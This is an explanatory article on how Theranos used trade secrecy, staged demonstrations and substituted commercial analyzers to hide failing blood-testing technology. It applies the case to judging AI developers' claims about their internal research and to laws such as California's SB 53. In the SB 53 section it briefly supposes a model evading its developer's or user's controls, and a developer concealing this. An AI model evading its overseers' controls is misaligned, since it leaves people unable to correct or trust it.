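# Theranos and the use of trade secrecy to hide failing technology, with its lessons for judging AI developers' claims about internal research

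## What Theranos sold, what it had, and why the case bears on AI developers

Theranos was a private American company that sold blood tests to the public from 2013 to 2016. It told patients, business partners and investors that a small machine of its own design could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a few drops of blood from a pricked finger. The machine could run only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on the company's menu, and it was unreliable on those. The company used other manufacturers' equipment for the rest. Theranos kept outsiders from finding this out partly by calling its methods trade secrets. In law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In 2022 two juries convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her second-in-command, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, of fraud.

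The trials, which lasted nearly four months each, made it possible to compare the company's laboratory records and its staff's testimony with what Holmes and Balwani had told outsiders. The case is therefore unusually well documented, and useful to anyone who has to judge a technology without being able to inspect it. People who follow artificial intelligence are often in that position, because AI developers describe what their unreleased models contribute to the developers' own research, and outsiders have little else to go on.

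### From founding to dissolution

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, and ran it as chief executive until 2018. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed both convictions, her stated goal was technology that could run blood tests on small fingerstick samples. Pharmaceutical companies were among the first partners and began studying the technology in 2008 and 2009, but those relationships soon deteriorated.

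Balwani joined in 2009 and later became president and chief operating officer. He and Holmes were a couple from 2004 to 2016. He handled the retail partners and oversaw the laboratory that tested patients' samples. Both he and Holmes dealt with investors and received regular reports on the company's finances. Who was responsible for what was disputed at the trials, though Holmes conceded that "ultimately all roads" led to her.

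In 2010 Theranos signed contracts with two chains with pharmacies, Walgreens and Safeway. Under the Walgreens plan, Theranos's own device would test customers' blood in the stores. By the public launch in September 2013, the plan had changed. Store staff collected the samples and couriers took them to a Theranos laboratory, so neither the customer nor the pharmacist saw the machine that produced a result.

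Theranos was short of money when it launched. Its corporate controller testified that it lost $57 million in 2012 and $92 million in 2013, with no revenue in either year. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that they had $15 million in cash. The company was spending up to $2 million a week, so it had perhaps two months left. Theranos sold one class of shares late that year and another in 2014, and raised more than $700 million from investors. The shares never traded on a public market, so the company did not have to make the regular financial disclosures that securities law requires of listed firms, and skeptics had no easy way to bet against it.

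A Walgreens representative testified that the pilot was not going as hoped and that the chain cut the number of stores due to offer the service. One reason was the high share of customers who had to give blood from a vein in the ordinary way. Walgreens could see this in its own stores, without access to the laboratory. At the time, Holmes and Balwani were telling investors that the partnership was growing.

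In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* published the first of John Carreyrou's reports on the limits of Theranos's technology and its reliance on other companies' machines. Federal inspectors arrived unannounced late that year and found deficiencies that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos later voided every patient result from the Edison, the only one of its own machines it had used on the public. The company closed its laboratories in 2016 and dissolved in September 2018.

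### How a blood test works, and why a few drops make it harder

A blood test measures how much of a substance a sample contains, or how many cells of some kind. Laboratories call the procedure for one substance an assay and the machine that runs it an analyzer. Different substances need different chemistry. To measure glucose or cholesterol, an analyzer mixes a little of the sample with a reagent that changes color according to how much of the substance is present, then measures the light that passes through. Laboratories call these "general chemistry" assays. Many hormones and proteins need an immunoassay, in which antibodies bind to the target and a chemical tag produces a signal that the machine can read. Counting blood cells takes another kind of instrument. A conventional laboratory therefore keeps several large analyzers, and a draw from a vein provides enough blood for all of them.

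Before running patients' samples, staff do a quality-control check on the analyzer. Erika Cheung, who joined Theranos as a laboratory associate straight from college, explained at trial that the operator runs material of known concentration and checks whether the result falls within an acceptable range of the true value. A pass gives some confidence that all the parts are working together, but it does not guarantee that the next patient's result is right, because the patient's sample may have problems that the control material lacks.

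Fingerstick samples pose several problems for a laboratory. A drop of blood is about a twentieth of a milliliter, while a standard tube from a vein holds several milliliters, so there is less blood to share among assays and often none left to repeat a doubtful one. A laboratory can increase the volume of a small sample by diluting it, but this weakens the signal and magnifies error. If a technician dilutes a sample tenfold, the analyzer measures a tenth of the original concentration, and the laboratory has to multiply the reading by ten, along with any error in it.

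Collection can also damage the blood. Red cells sometimes burst, which is called hemolysis, and spill their contents into the rest of the sample. Adam Rosendorff, a former Theranos laboratory director, testified that hemolysis can interfere with the detection of many substances and was more common in Theranos's fingerstick samples than in standard vein samples. For example, red cells hold far more potassium than the surrounding fluid does, so a damaged sample from a healthy person can falsely show a dangerously high potassium level.

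Some tests work well on a single drop of blood, such as the glucose checks that people with diabetes do at home every day. Theranos's promise was so ambitious because it covered hundreds of tests, drawn from several kinds of chemistry, at the accuracy of a full laboratory.

### The Edison, the miniLab and the modified analyzers

The Edison, a miniaturized analyzer that ran immunoassays, was the only machine built by Theranos that ever tested a patient's sample. Court papers also call it the 3.5 device or the Theranos Proprietary System, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) called it the earlier-generation TSPU. The company's chemists had got further than its engineers. Theranos developed some 300 small-sample assays, but only a dozen ever ran on the Edison. Holmes and Balwani pressed laboratory staff to move more tests onto it, even though the staff worried about its accuracy.

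Those worries came largely from the quality-control checks. Cheung testified that the Edison failed one in four of them. Staff did not use a machine on patients when it had failed its check, but this did not reassure Cheung. She reasoned that such frequent failures across the whole system had a common cause, which switching to another Edison would not fix. When Kingshuk Das, who became a laboratory director in March 2016, told Holmes that the machines had apparently not performed "from the very beginning", she blamed the poor results on failures in how the laboratory was run. Das had reviewed the company's own data for 2014 and 2015 and found her explanation unsatisfying.

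Theranos intended the miniLab, a later machine, to run a wider range of tests in one box than the Edison could. It was still in development while Holmes ran the company, and Theranos never used it to test a patient's sample. An investor who heard about "the Theranos device" could easily assume that one machine had both the miniLab's range and the Edison's record of use.

To fill much of the gap, Theranos modified commercial analyzers, including some made by Siemens, to accept fingerstick samples. It collected blood from a finger in a tiny proprietary tube, the "nanotainer", and tested it on either an Edison or a modified analyzer. Theranos also ran some patients' tests on unmodified commercial machines.

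When Theranos ran a sample on an unaltered Siemens machine, the patient got roughly the accuracy that Siemens had established. But a manufacturer establishes accuracy for the analyzer as sold, on the type of sample it was designed for. Once Theranos had changed both, the manufacturer's evidence was no longer enough to establish how accurate the test was. Theranos needed its own validation, meaning evidence, gathered against a trusted reference, that the altered method performed as claimed. Federal inspectors found quality-control failures on the modified analyzers as well as on the Edison.

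### Verdicts, sentences and appeals

A federal grand jury indicted Holmes and Balwani in 2018, after a two-and-a-half-year investigation. The indictment that went to trial had 12 counts. Most alleged wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception, and two alleged conspiracy to commit it. The trial judge, Edward Davila, separated the two cases after Holmes disclosed that she would accuse Balwani of abusing her, and the outcomes were quite different.

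| Counts | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy against investors, 2010–2015 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy against patients, 2013–2016 | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 3–5 | Wire fraud, three investors who bought shares in late 2013 | Hung jury | Guilty |
| 6–8 | Wire fraud, three investors who bought shares in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 9 | Wire fraud involving a patient | Dismissed during trial | Guilty |
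| 10–12 | Wire fraud involving patients | Not guilty | Guilty |

All four of Holmes's convictions concern investors. Her acquittals on the patient counts do not show that the tests worked, because the jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved that she set out to defraud patients, not whether the patients' results were accurate.

Davila sentenced Holmes to 11 years and 3 months in prison and Balwani to 12 years and 11 months. In May 2023 he ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution, for which they are jointly liable. About $397 million was for twelve investors and $54.5 million for Safeway and Walgreens.

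Holmes and Balwani both appealed, and one of their main complaints was that former laboratory staff had testified as ordinary witnesses while giving what amounted to expert scientific opinions. On 24 February 2025, a three-judge panel upheld the convictions, the sentences and the restitution order. Judge Nguyen (2025), writing for the panel in *USA v. Holmes*, called the vision that Holmes and Balwani had sold "nothing more than a mirage". The panel agreed that some of the testimony was expert opinion but held that any error was harmless.

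The Ninth Circuit denied Holmes's request for a rehearing in May 2025 (Local News Matters, *Court unanimously denies Theranos CEO's request for rehearing on fraud conviction*, 2025). On 22 December 2025 it issued an amended opinion with the same outcome and also denied Balwani's request.

Balwani then petitioned the Supreme Court (*Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States*, No. 25-1330, 2026). Holmes was not a party to the petition. According to Berg (2026), in *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*, he argued on procedural grounds that prosecutors had left false testimony by investors uncorrected, and that the appeals court had used the wrong standard of review when it rejected this claim. The government waived its right to respond, and the petition was listed for the justices' conference of 28 September 2026. The justices declined to hear it, according to Law360's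 *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. The refusal is not a ruling on the merits, but it leaves the Ninth Circuit's judgment in place.

Holmes has also sought clemency, as ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reported in January, when she had almost six years left to serve. In late September she was still at Federal Prison Camp Bryan, a minimum-security prison in Texas, according to The News International's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes approved for halfway house move next year* (2026). She is scheduled to move to a halfway house in Del Valle, Texas, on 23 August 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026).

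### The question about AI

An AI developer's released products are easier to check than the Edison was. Anyone with an account can put questions to a public model and compare its answers with a rival's. The resemblance to Theranos begins with internal models, which a company uses but has not released. Staff can use them to write code, run experiments or suggest what to try next. A developer's internal research capability is how much its own AI systems, including unreleased models, contribute to its AI research.

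One way to measure this is the research speedup, which is the time a piece of research would take without AI help divided by the time it takes with it. A project that would have taken ten weeks but took five has a speedup of 2. Outsiders usually see neither figure. Even the people who did the work may be guessing at the ten weeks, since a company rarely does the same project twice, so a developer could report its speedup in good faith and still be badly wrong. Blood testing is different because a second laboratory can measure a patient's potassium to check the first result.

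An AI developer could also have reasons to overstate or understate its progress in internal research. It may overstate to raise money, because investors will pay more for a company whose models help to build better models. Overstatement may also attract researchers who want to work at the leading laboratory, and discourage rivals from trying to catch up. A developer may understate to avoid attention from regulators, who might respond to news of rapid automated research with required tests, reporting duties or delays. It may also want to keep rivals from learning that a method works, since knowing that alone could help them decide where to spend their money. The same company may give investors and regulators different accounts, and rivals may hear either one.

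The Theranos convictions are not evidence that any AI developer is using secrecy to mislead people. The case also shows only one form such deception could take, because Theranos could gain only by exaggerating what its technology could do. Its failures left evidence that executives couldn't control, including patients with wrong results and employees who had watched the machines fail. A company that hid a success might leave far less evidence, because its products would work, its customers would have no complaint, and the people who knew the truth might be pleased with how things were going.

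## Establishing exactly what was claimed

Outsiders who cannot inspect a technology can still establish what its owner said about it. What Theranos said or left unsaid falls into four kinds, and showing that each one misleads takes different evidence. A statement of fact about the present or past, such as how many tests a machine runs, is true or false when the speaker makes it. A forecast is not yet true or false, but the speaker may not believe it or may know something that rules it out. A half-truth is accurate but misleads because of what the speaker leaves out. The fourth kind is silence, where the speaker says nothing on the point.

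The fullest list of these statements is in two civil complaints that the SEC filed in March 2018, one against Holmes and Theranos and one against Balwani. Holmes and Theranos settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The criminal trials later produced sworn evidence on many of the same points.

### What the machine could do

The SEC (2018) alleged in its complaint against Holmes that she told Walgreens in 2010 that the miniLab could perform about 90% of the tests a large central laboratory could. She and Balwani told one investor that their analyzer could process more than 1,000 of the billing codes that American laboratories use for tests. In its complaint against Balwani, the SEC (2018) alleged that he told an investor in 2014 that the laboratory had 150 to 200 fingerstick tests in operation.

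These were all statements of present fact, and all were far from the truth. At its peak, the laboratory ran 12 tests on the Edison and 50 to 60 on modified analyzers, for a total of at most 72 fingerstick tests across all manufacturers' machines. Theranos ran the remaining 100 or more tests on standard equipment or sent them to other laboratories.

Other statements are harder to call false. Balwani sent a potential investor a slide with the words "Theranos runs any test available in central laboratories" and a picture of a pricked finger. "Theranos" could mean the company, which could run vein samples on commercial machines like any other lab, or its device. The picture suggested the device. Some investors also received a slide headed "Theranos Systems", which showed the Edison and the miniLab but none of the commercial analyzers that ran most of the tests.

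### Military use

Brian Grossman, who invested in 2014, testified that Holmes and Balwani told him Theranos had earned $200 million from the Department of Defense. The SEC put the true figure at about $300,000, from three contracts. It also alleged that Balwani told a potential investor in late 2013 that 75% of current revenue came from the military. The corporate controller testified that Theranos had no revenue in 2013.

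Holmes also told investors that the military had used the technology in Afghanistan and on medical evacuation helicopters. General James Mattis, who met Holmes while he led US Central Command and later joined her board, testified that the military never deployed the Edison. According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts*, he had proposed testing the device alongside existing methods, but the experiment was not complete when he left the command.

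Holmes's claims about the military had some basis in fact. The military had used Theranos's technology in a study of burns, and several of its divisions had held talks with the company. Nguyen recounted that on a recorded call in December 2013, Holmes told investors that Theranos had been doing "a lot of work for special operations command" and had created a system that "can be used in remote areas". Someone who already believed that the device was flying on helicopters would hear this as confirmation. Taken alone, though, "can be used in remote areas" might describe only what the system was designed to do.

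### Revenue

Dishonest revenue forecasts are often hard to distinguish from merely optimistic ones, but the SEC could compare what Theranos told different audiences about the same year.

| Who received the figure | When | What Theranos told them about 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential investors | October 2014 | Revenue of $120–140 million for the year |
| Potential insurers | October 2014 | A net loss of $8–9 million a month |
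| The firm valuing its common stock | By October 2014 | Revenue of about $1 million for the year |
| A potential investor | August 2015 | Revenue of $108 million, as an actual result |

Theranos recorded little more than $100,000 in revenue for 2014. Balwani told investors that October that he was confident in the projection, partly because more than nine months of the year had already passed. The forecast was therefore mostly a claim about revenue the company had already earned. Balwani knew how much money was coming in, and a company with almost no revenue by October could not realistically reach $120 million by December. In August 2015, according to the SEC, Holmes presented the $108 million as the company's financial results for 2014 rather than as a forecast.

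For 2015, Theranos projected revenue of about $1 billion, and Lisa Peterson, another 2014 investor, testified that her documents showed a profit of $230 million. The company reported total income of $1,944,948 to the tax authority in 2015. That figure is before most expenses, so any profit would have been smaller. Holmes blamed the projections on assumptions in Balwani's financial model, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes — Direct (Continued)*.

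### Press articles

In June 2014 *Fortune* put Holmes on its cover. In the article, Roger Parloff wrote that Theranos "does not buy any analyzers from third parties" and offered more than 200 tests without a syringe. While he was preparing it, Holmes emailed him that it was "ok to say" the analytical systems were about the size of a desktop computer. The SEC considered this misleading because she was describing the miniLab, which the laboratory did not use on patients.

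Holmes did not correct the article, or similar ones in the *Wall Street Journal* and *Wired*, and Theranos put all three in the binders it sent to investors, alongside its own slides and reports bearing the logos of drug companies that had not endorsed them. Failing to correct the articles might have counted only as silence, since a company usually has no duty to correct a journalist's mistake. But investors would naturally read an article in such a binder as the company's own account, with the added authority of an independent magazine. Anyone who finds the same claim in a company's slides and in the press should check whether the journalist had any source besides the company.

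Parloff published a long correction in December 2015. According to *Elizabeth Holmes's Fortune cover star moment* (Sen, 2026), he described evasive answers that he should have pursued and that Holmes had explained by citing "trade secrets".

### When a misleading statement is fraud

To convict someone of wire fraud, US prosecutors must prove a scheme to defraud, a material falsehood, intent to defraud, and the use of electronic communications. A falsehood is material if it could influence the decision of the person who hears it. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main civil tool, bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also bans omitting material facts needed to keep other statements from being misleading. Recklessness can be enough in a civil case, which is why the SEC repeatedly alleged that Holmes "knew, or was reckless in not knowing" the truth.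 The criminal juries had to find intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading omissions covers half-truths but not pure silence. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

The law gives more leeway to forecasts and opinions than to statements of fact, but that leeway has limits. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share registration documents, the Supreme Court explained that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker omits facts that undercut its apparent basis. The Ninth Circuit has applied this reasoning to Rule 10b-5. Congress also gave listed companies some protection from private lawsuits over forecasts that carry meaningful warnings. Theranos could not use that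 protection because it was a private company, and the protection does not cover cases brought by the SEC or prosecutors.

In the SEC's press release announcing the charges, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Steven Peikin, then co-director of enforcement, pointed out that being private or unfinished did not exempt Theranos from the basic rules. His colleague Jina Choi added that innovators must tell investors "what their technology can do today, not just what they hope".

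### Holmes's defense and the prosecution's answer

Holmes's defense was that she had described a future she believed in. She told the jury that she had wanted to talk about what the company could do in one, five or ten years. She testified that investors "weren't interested in today, or tomorrow or next month" (Michigan Public, *Elizabeth Holmes spent 7 days defending herself against fraud*). Her lawyer had told jurors at the start of the trial that she had worked for 15 years to make Theranos succeed and that "coming up short is not a crime" (Fortune, *Theranos founder testifies her deception was for legitimate business reasons*). After the verdict, her lawyers also attacked the evidence of a conspiracy, arguing that one text message gave "no inkling" that she and Balwani were plotting to defraud the investor Rupert Murdoch (Fortune, 2022).

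This defense has some merit, because investors in a young company pay mainly for its future, and Theranos really was developing the miniLab. If Holmes had told investors that the device was unfinished and that she expected it to run hundreds of tests within a few years, her belief would have been a good answer to a charge of fraud, even if the project had failed.

Prosecutors answered that Holmes and Balwani had lied about the present. At a hearing after the trials, prosecutor Kelly Volkar accused the pair of deceiving an investor about their laboratory and "the state of the technology" to get money, according to Courthouse News. The claims that Theranos bought no analyzers and that the military had used its device in Afghanistan were false, whatever Holmes believed about the miniLab's future. Believing that investors will eventually do well doesn't help a defendant either. The Supreme Court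 confirmed in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who obtains money through a material lie can be guilty of wire fraud without meaning to cause a loss.

Much of the dispute is about what "can" means. "The device can run 200 tests" might mean that it does so now, or that its design should eventually allow it. Sen noted that Holmes was still arguing about the word in *You Can See Everything*, a 2026 documentary about her. A listener can often find out which meaning is intended by asking how many tests the device ran on patients last week.

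### What the verdicts do and do not establish

The jury convicted Holmes on four of the 11 counts that reached it. Bower (2026), in *You Can See Everything Elizabeth Holmes Said Under Oath*, noted that her sentence has since been reduced to 10 years and 3 months.

The convictions establish that Holmes took part in a scheme to get investors' money through material deception, and that she meant to deceive them. They do not establish which statements did it. Prosecutors offered seven categories of falsehood:

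- the device's capabilities
- the company's finances
- the demonstrations
- the Walgreens partnership
- military work
- the use of other companies' machines
- the supposed validation by drug companies

A guilty verdict does not show which categories persuaded the jurors. Nguyen relied on the breadth of these categories when she held that testimony about the Edison's unreliability was not essential to the case. The laboratory's records are better evidence of what the device could do than the verdict is.

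It is also hard to conclude much from the fact that Holmes was acquitted on the patient counts and Balwani was convicted. Balwani ran the laboratory, and prosecutors had evidence linking him to inaccurate results and to the purchase of advertisements in Arizona. Holmes was further from the patients. But the two juries also heard different evidence and arguments, including Holmes's testimony at her trial, so nobody can isolate the reason for the different verdicts. Davila described the pair's objective as "to secure investor money to support the company through fraud", according to the Mountain View Voice. That description fits Holmes's acquittals, but Davila wrote it in a ruling that let Balwani's patient convictions stand.

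### Sorting AI developers' statements

AI developers' statements about their internal research can be sorted in the same way, but different people could disprove them. A supplier that had sold Theranos an analyzer could have disproved *Fortune*'s sentence about third parties, whereas most records of how an AI developer does its research are inside the company.

Some of the statements are precise. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer programs, and wrote that it had sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, leading to "a 1% reduction in Gemini's training time". This statement describes a past result and gives a number, a named model and a defined quantity. Google's engineers could check it against their training records, as could a regulator with the power to demand them.

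The share of code that AI writes is also a present fact, but it is easy to misread. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the figure was "well over 30%". He was counting code where engineers had accepted AI suggestions. Someone with access to Google's logs could check that number, but not whether AI did 30% of the engineering, because accepting a suggested line may save a few seconds or a whole afternoon. Pichai did not claim that it did, but a listener could easily get that impression.

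Reported speedups are often people's own estimates. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, published in December 2025, described Anthropic employees using the company's Claude models in 60% of their work and "achieving a 50% productivity boost". It stated that employees had estimated both figures themselves. The survey responses could show whether Anthropic reported those estimates accurately, but not whether the estimates were right.

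In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", and said that staff had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. "Instrumental" has no agreed threshold, so an employee could prove the statement false only by showing that the model had contributed almost nothing. To judge whether the statement is a half-truth, an outsider would need to know how much of the work people still did.

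OpenAI has also published forecasts. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it had set a goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and a full automated researcher by March 2028. He added a plain warning, which Theranos's projections lacked: "We may totally fail at this goal." The post's only claim about the present was that OpenAI had set the goal, which internal planning documents could confirm. The first deadline has passed, but the post gave no test for what counts as an intern, so people could disagree about whether a given system met the goal.

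A developer may also report that a model lacks a capability. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model in November 2025, Anthropic concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It based this partly on a survey of its own staff. If such a conclusion underestimated a released model, customers could find some evidence of this by giving the model research tasks, but they could not test an internal model this way.

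### Enforcement against false AI claims

US regulators punish companies that exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in its investment models when it had not. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its product removed the need for people to take orders, but most orders still needed human help. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC brought similar charges against the founder of Nate, a shopping app.

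The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In these cases, enforcers could establish fairly simple facts about a product on sale. A false claim about internal research is harder to detect because no customer uses the thing described. But the same anti-fraud rules apply if a developer makes such a claim to sell shares.

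California's SB 53, an AI law in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to say anything materially untrue or misleading about the catastrophic risk that their frontier models pose, or about how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

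SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make mass-casualty weapons, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A false claim that AI has doubled the pace of research is not, on its face, a statement about any of these.

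### Understatement and silence

A company can break US law by hiding good news. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued, arguing that the denials had kept the share price down, and the Supreme Court allowed their case to continue. An AI developer that falsely denied a research breakthrough while investors or employees were selling its shares could face a similar claim. A developer that knowingly lied to a federal agency about its capabilities could also be committing a crime under the general false-statements law, even if it gained no money. SB 53 would apply if a developer understated its capabilities in a way that misled people about catastrophic risk, for example by denying that an internal model had evaded the company's controls.

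A developer that stays silent has much less to fear. Listed companies must file regular reports, but they are not specifically required to include a research speedup. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models and to send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries cover risk and are not made public. A developer whose internal models had made its research five times faster could therefore keep that figure to itself, unless it was relevant to catastrophic risk or to something the company had already said.

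## Finding out which machine produced the result

A blood test report gives the patient a number and a normal range. It rarely names the analyzer, so a hormone level from a Siemens machine looks the same as one from an Edison. Theranos could therefore run a working service on other companies' machines while customers credited its own. This is substitution, which means producing a result by a method other than the one the audience is led to credit. Checking the result's accuracy may not expose the substitution, because the substitute may work well. Anyone who wants to know whether a new machine works also has to find out whether that machine produced the result.

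### How other companies' machines came to run most of the tests

The SEC's complaint against Balwani gives the fullest account of how this happened. The Edison could run only immunoassays, one sample at a time, so in 2009 Holmes and Balwani turned the company toward building the miniLab. In 2010 Holmes sent materials to Walgreens stating that Theranos would be ready to test blood on its own analyzer in stores by the end of that year, but it was not ready by then.

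In 2011 Walgreens executives raised the concern that the miniLab might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration and that every store might need certification as a laboratory. The two companies agreed in 2012 to launch in two phases. Theranos would first run the tests on miniLabs in its own central laboratories, then move the machines into stores once regulators had approved them. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also meant that Walgreens would not see the tests being run.

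As the September 2013 launch approached, the miniLab still lacked some of the testing methods it was supposed to combine, and Theranos had not finished the scientific checks needed to run even one patient test on it. Holmes and Balwani fell back on the Edison, which could not run general chemistry tests or many others that doctors order every day. In July 2013 they asked the company's engineers to modify commercial analyzers, which could typically process only vein samples, to accept fingerstick samples. The scientists had about two months to get as many tests as possible working on the modified analyzers before the stores opened.

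At its peak, the laboratory was running 12 kinds of test on the Edison, 50 to 60 on modified analyzers, and 100 or more on standard machines or at outside laboratories. These figures do not show what share of patients' results came from each machine, because each kind of test counts once however often doctors order it. But the SEC stated in its press release that the "vast majority" of patient tests were run on other manufacturers' analyzers. The Edison would have struggled to handle a large share anyway. Cheung testified that it processed one assay for one patient at a time, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*.

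Laboratories can properly use Siemens analyzers, and most buy their machines from other companies. But Walgreens was paying Theranos for something its competitors could not buy. At the end of 2013, it agreed to pay Theranos part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early to help expand the service. The SEC alleged that Walgreens would not have done so if it had known that other companies' machines were running most of the tests.

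### What dilution does to a measurement

The commercial analyzers needed more liquid than a few drops of blood could supply, so Theranos diluted the samples. How much the dilution matters depends on the kind of error the analyzer makes.

Suppose a patient's blood contains 100 units of some substance, the healthy range is 85 to 115, and the analyzer can be wrong by up to 2 units in either direction at any concentration.

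| Dilution | Concentration in the analyzer | Possible readings | Reported result, after multiplying back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98–102 | 98–102 |
| Fivefold | 20 | 18–22 | 90–110 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 8–12 | 80–120 |

A tenfold dilution can give a healthy patient an abnormal result even when the analyzer is working as well as before. In general, if the true concentration is C, the dilution factor is D and the analyzer's error is e, the reported result is D × (C/D + e), which equals C + De.

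An error proportional to the concentration does not grow in this way. If the analyzer always reads 2% high, the final result will be 2% high with or without dilution. Real analyzers make both kinds of error, and the fixed kind matters most at low concentrations, such as those in diluted samples. Dilution also adds its own error. If a technician adds slightly too much liquid and makes the sample 10.5 times weaker instead of 10, multiplying by 10 turns a true value of 100 into about 95.

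Ordinary laboratories also dilute samples, usually because a substance is too concentrated for the analyzer to read, and enough of it remains after dilution to measure. Theranos diluted samples with normal concentrations because it had collected too little blood, which could leave too little of the substance to measure accurately. A patient who learned that a result had come from a Siemens machine might therefore have been reassured too soon.

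### How Theranos hid the other machines

In July and August 2013, while engineers were still modifying the commercial analyzers, Theranos gave demonstrations to Walgreens executives. The SEC alleged that Holmes told employees to put both Edisons and miniLabs in the demonstration room. Staff pricked the executives' fingers there and, without telling them, ran some of the tests on modified commercial machines. The Press Herald reported that, according to the SEC's allegations, one tour included a room full of miniLabs that Theranos could not use for clinical testing.

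Investors had a similar experience. After meeting with Holmes, they would go to another room to see the analyzers. A technician would collect a few drops of blood in a nanotainer and either put the sample into an analyzer or take it away.

Even when a sample went into the device, the device did not necessarily test it. Nguyen described guests who believed that an Edison or miniLab was analyzing their blood when it was running a "null protocol". *Theranos blood-test machine demos for VIPs rigged to hide any failures* (2022) explained that this setting activated the machine without analyzing anything. Staff ran some of those guests' samples on other manufacturers' machines.

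Much of the evidence about the demonstrations came from Daniel Edlin, a college friend of Holmes's brother Christian. He joined Theranos in 2011 and organized tours for investors, board members and business partners, according to O'Brien (2021), in *He took a job with his college buddy's sister, Elizabeth Holmes*. Prosecutors showed him an email in which a software developer recommended using a "demo app" that "shields protocol failures from the client". According to Prison Professors, a website for people facing prison, Edlin agreed that a machine with this app would still appear to be working if an error had prevented a result. Atkins (2021), in *Theranos' Test Demo Hid Failures From Investors, Jury Told*, reported that staff had programmed the devices this way on at least one occasion, but the testimony does not show that Theranos used the app every time.

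CBS News' *Theranos Trial* described a 2013 email, copied to Holmes, in which managers told Edlin to change or remove certain results from visitors' demonstration tests. In another email, laboratory staff were told to "hand-off" fingerstick samples so that the laboratory, rather than the device, could process them. Rupert Murdoch, who had given a fingerstick sample at a demonstration, asked Holmes about the test in 2015 because he had never received the results.

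Edlin denied trying to deceive anyone. On cross-examination he agreed that he had never put forward information he believed to be false, and he said he had relied on Daniel Young, a senior Theranos scientist, for information about the technology. The defense emphasized how little technical knowledge he had, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Daniel Edlin*. His account may well be true, but his sincerity would not make the demonstrations any more reliable as evidence about the machine. One employee can greet the guests, another can set up the device and a third can run the samples upstairs, and perhaps none of them knows what the guests have been told.

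Theranos hid error messages in demonstrations from visitors who were deciding whether the device was ready for use, and the failures were some of the best evidence those visitors could have seen. There is a case for hiding such messages when a company shows an unfinished product, as companies often do, because a visitor who wants to see how a device is meant to work may not care about a software fault.

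Some investors tried the service by taking a doctor's order to a Walgreens store. This was a better test than watching a demonstration, since patients used the same service. But the SEC alleged that Holmes told employees to remove tests from investors' orders if Theranos could not run them on a fingerstick sample. The investors would then have only a finger pricked and see no sign that other customers needed a needle in the arm. This could work only if Theranos knew which customers were investors, so an investor who sent a friend without telling anyone would probably have learned more.

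According to the SEC, Balwani also told laboratory employees to use code names for the other machines in the laboratory's software, so that other employees would not know Theranos was using them on patients. An employee who looked up a test could find a machine's name without learning who had made it. Holmes later testified that the company limited what it disclosed about the modified analyzers to protect trade secrets, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes*.

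The manufacturers were harder to deceive, because they knew who bought their analyzers. According to Fortune (2017), investors who sued Theranos claimed that it had formed shell companies to secretly buy commercial laboratory equipment, which it then used in fraudulent demonstrations. The filings drew on depositions from 22 former employees. The suit was settled, so no court ruled on the claim. If the claim was true, even the manufacturers' salespeople might not have known that Theranos was a customer.

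Cheung testified that while she worked at Theranos, the company gave regulators results from established commercial methods instead of results from its own machine, the Edison. A regulator could have checked those results carefully and found them accurate without learning anything about the Edison.

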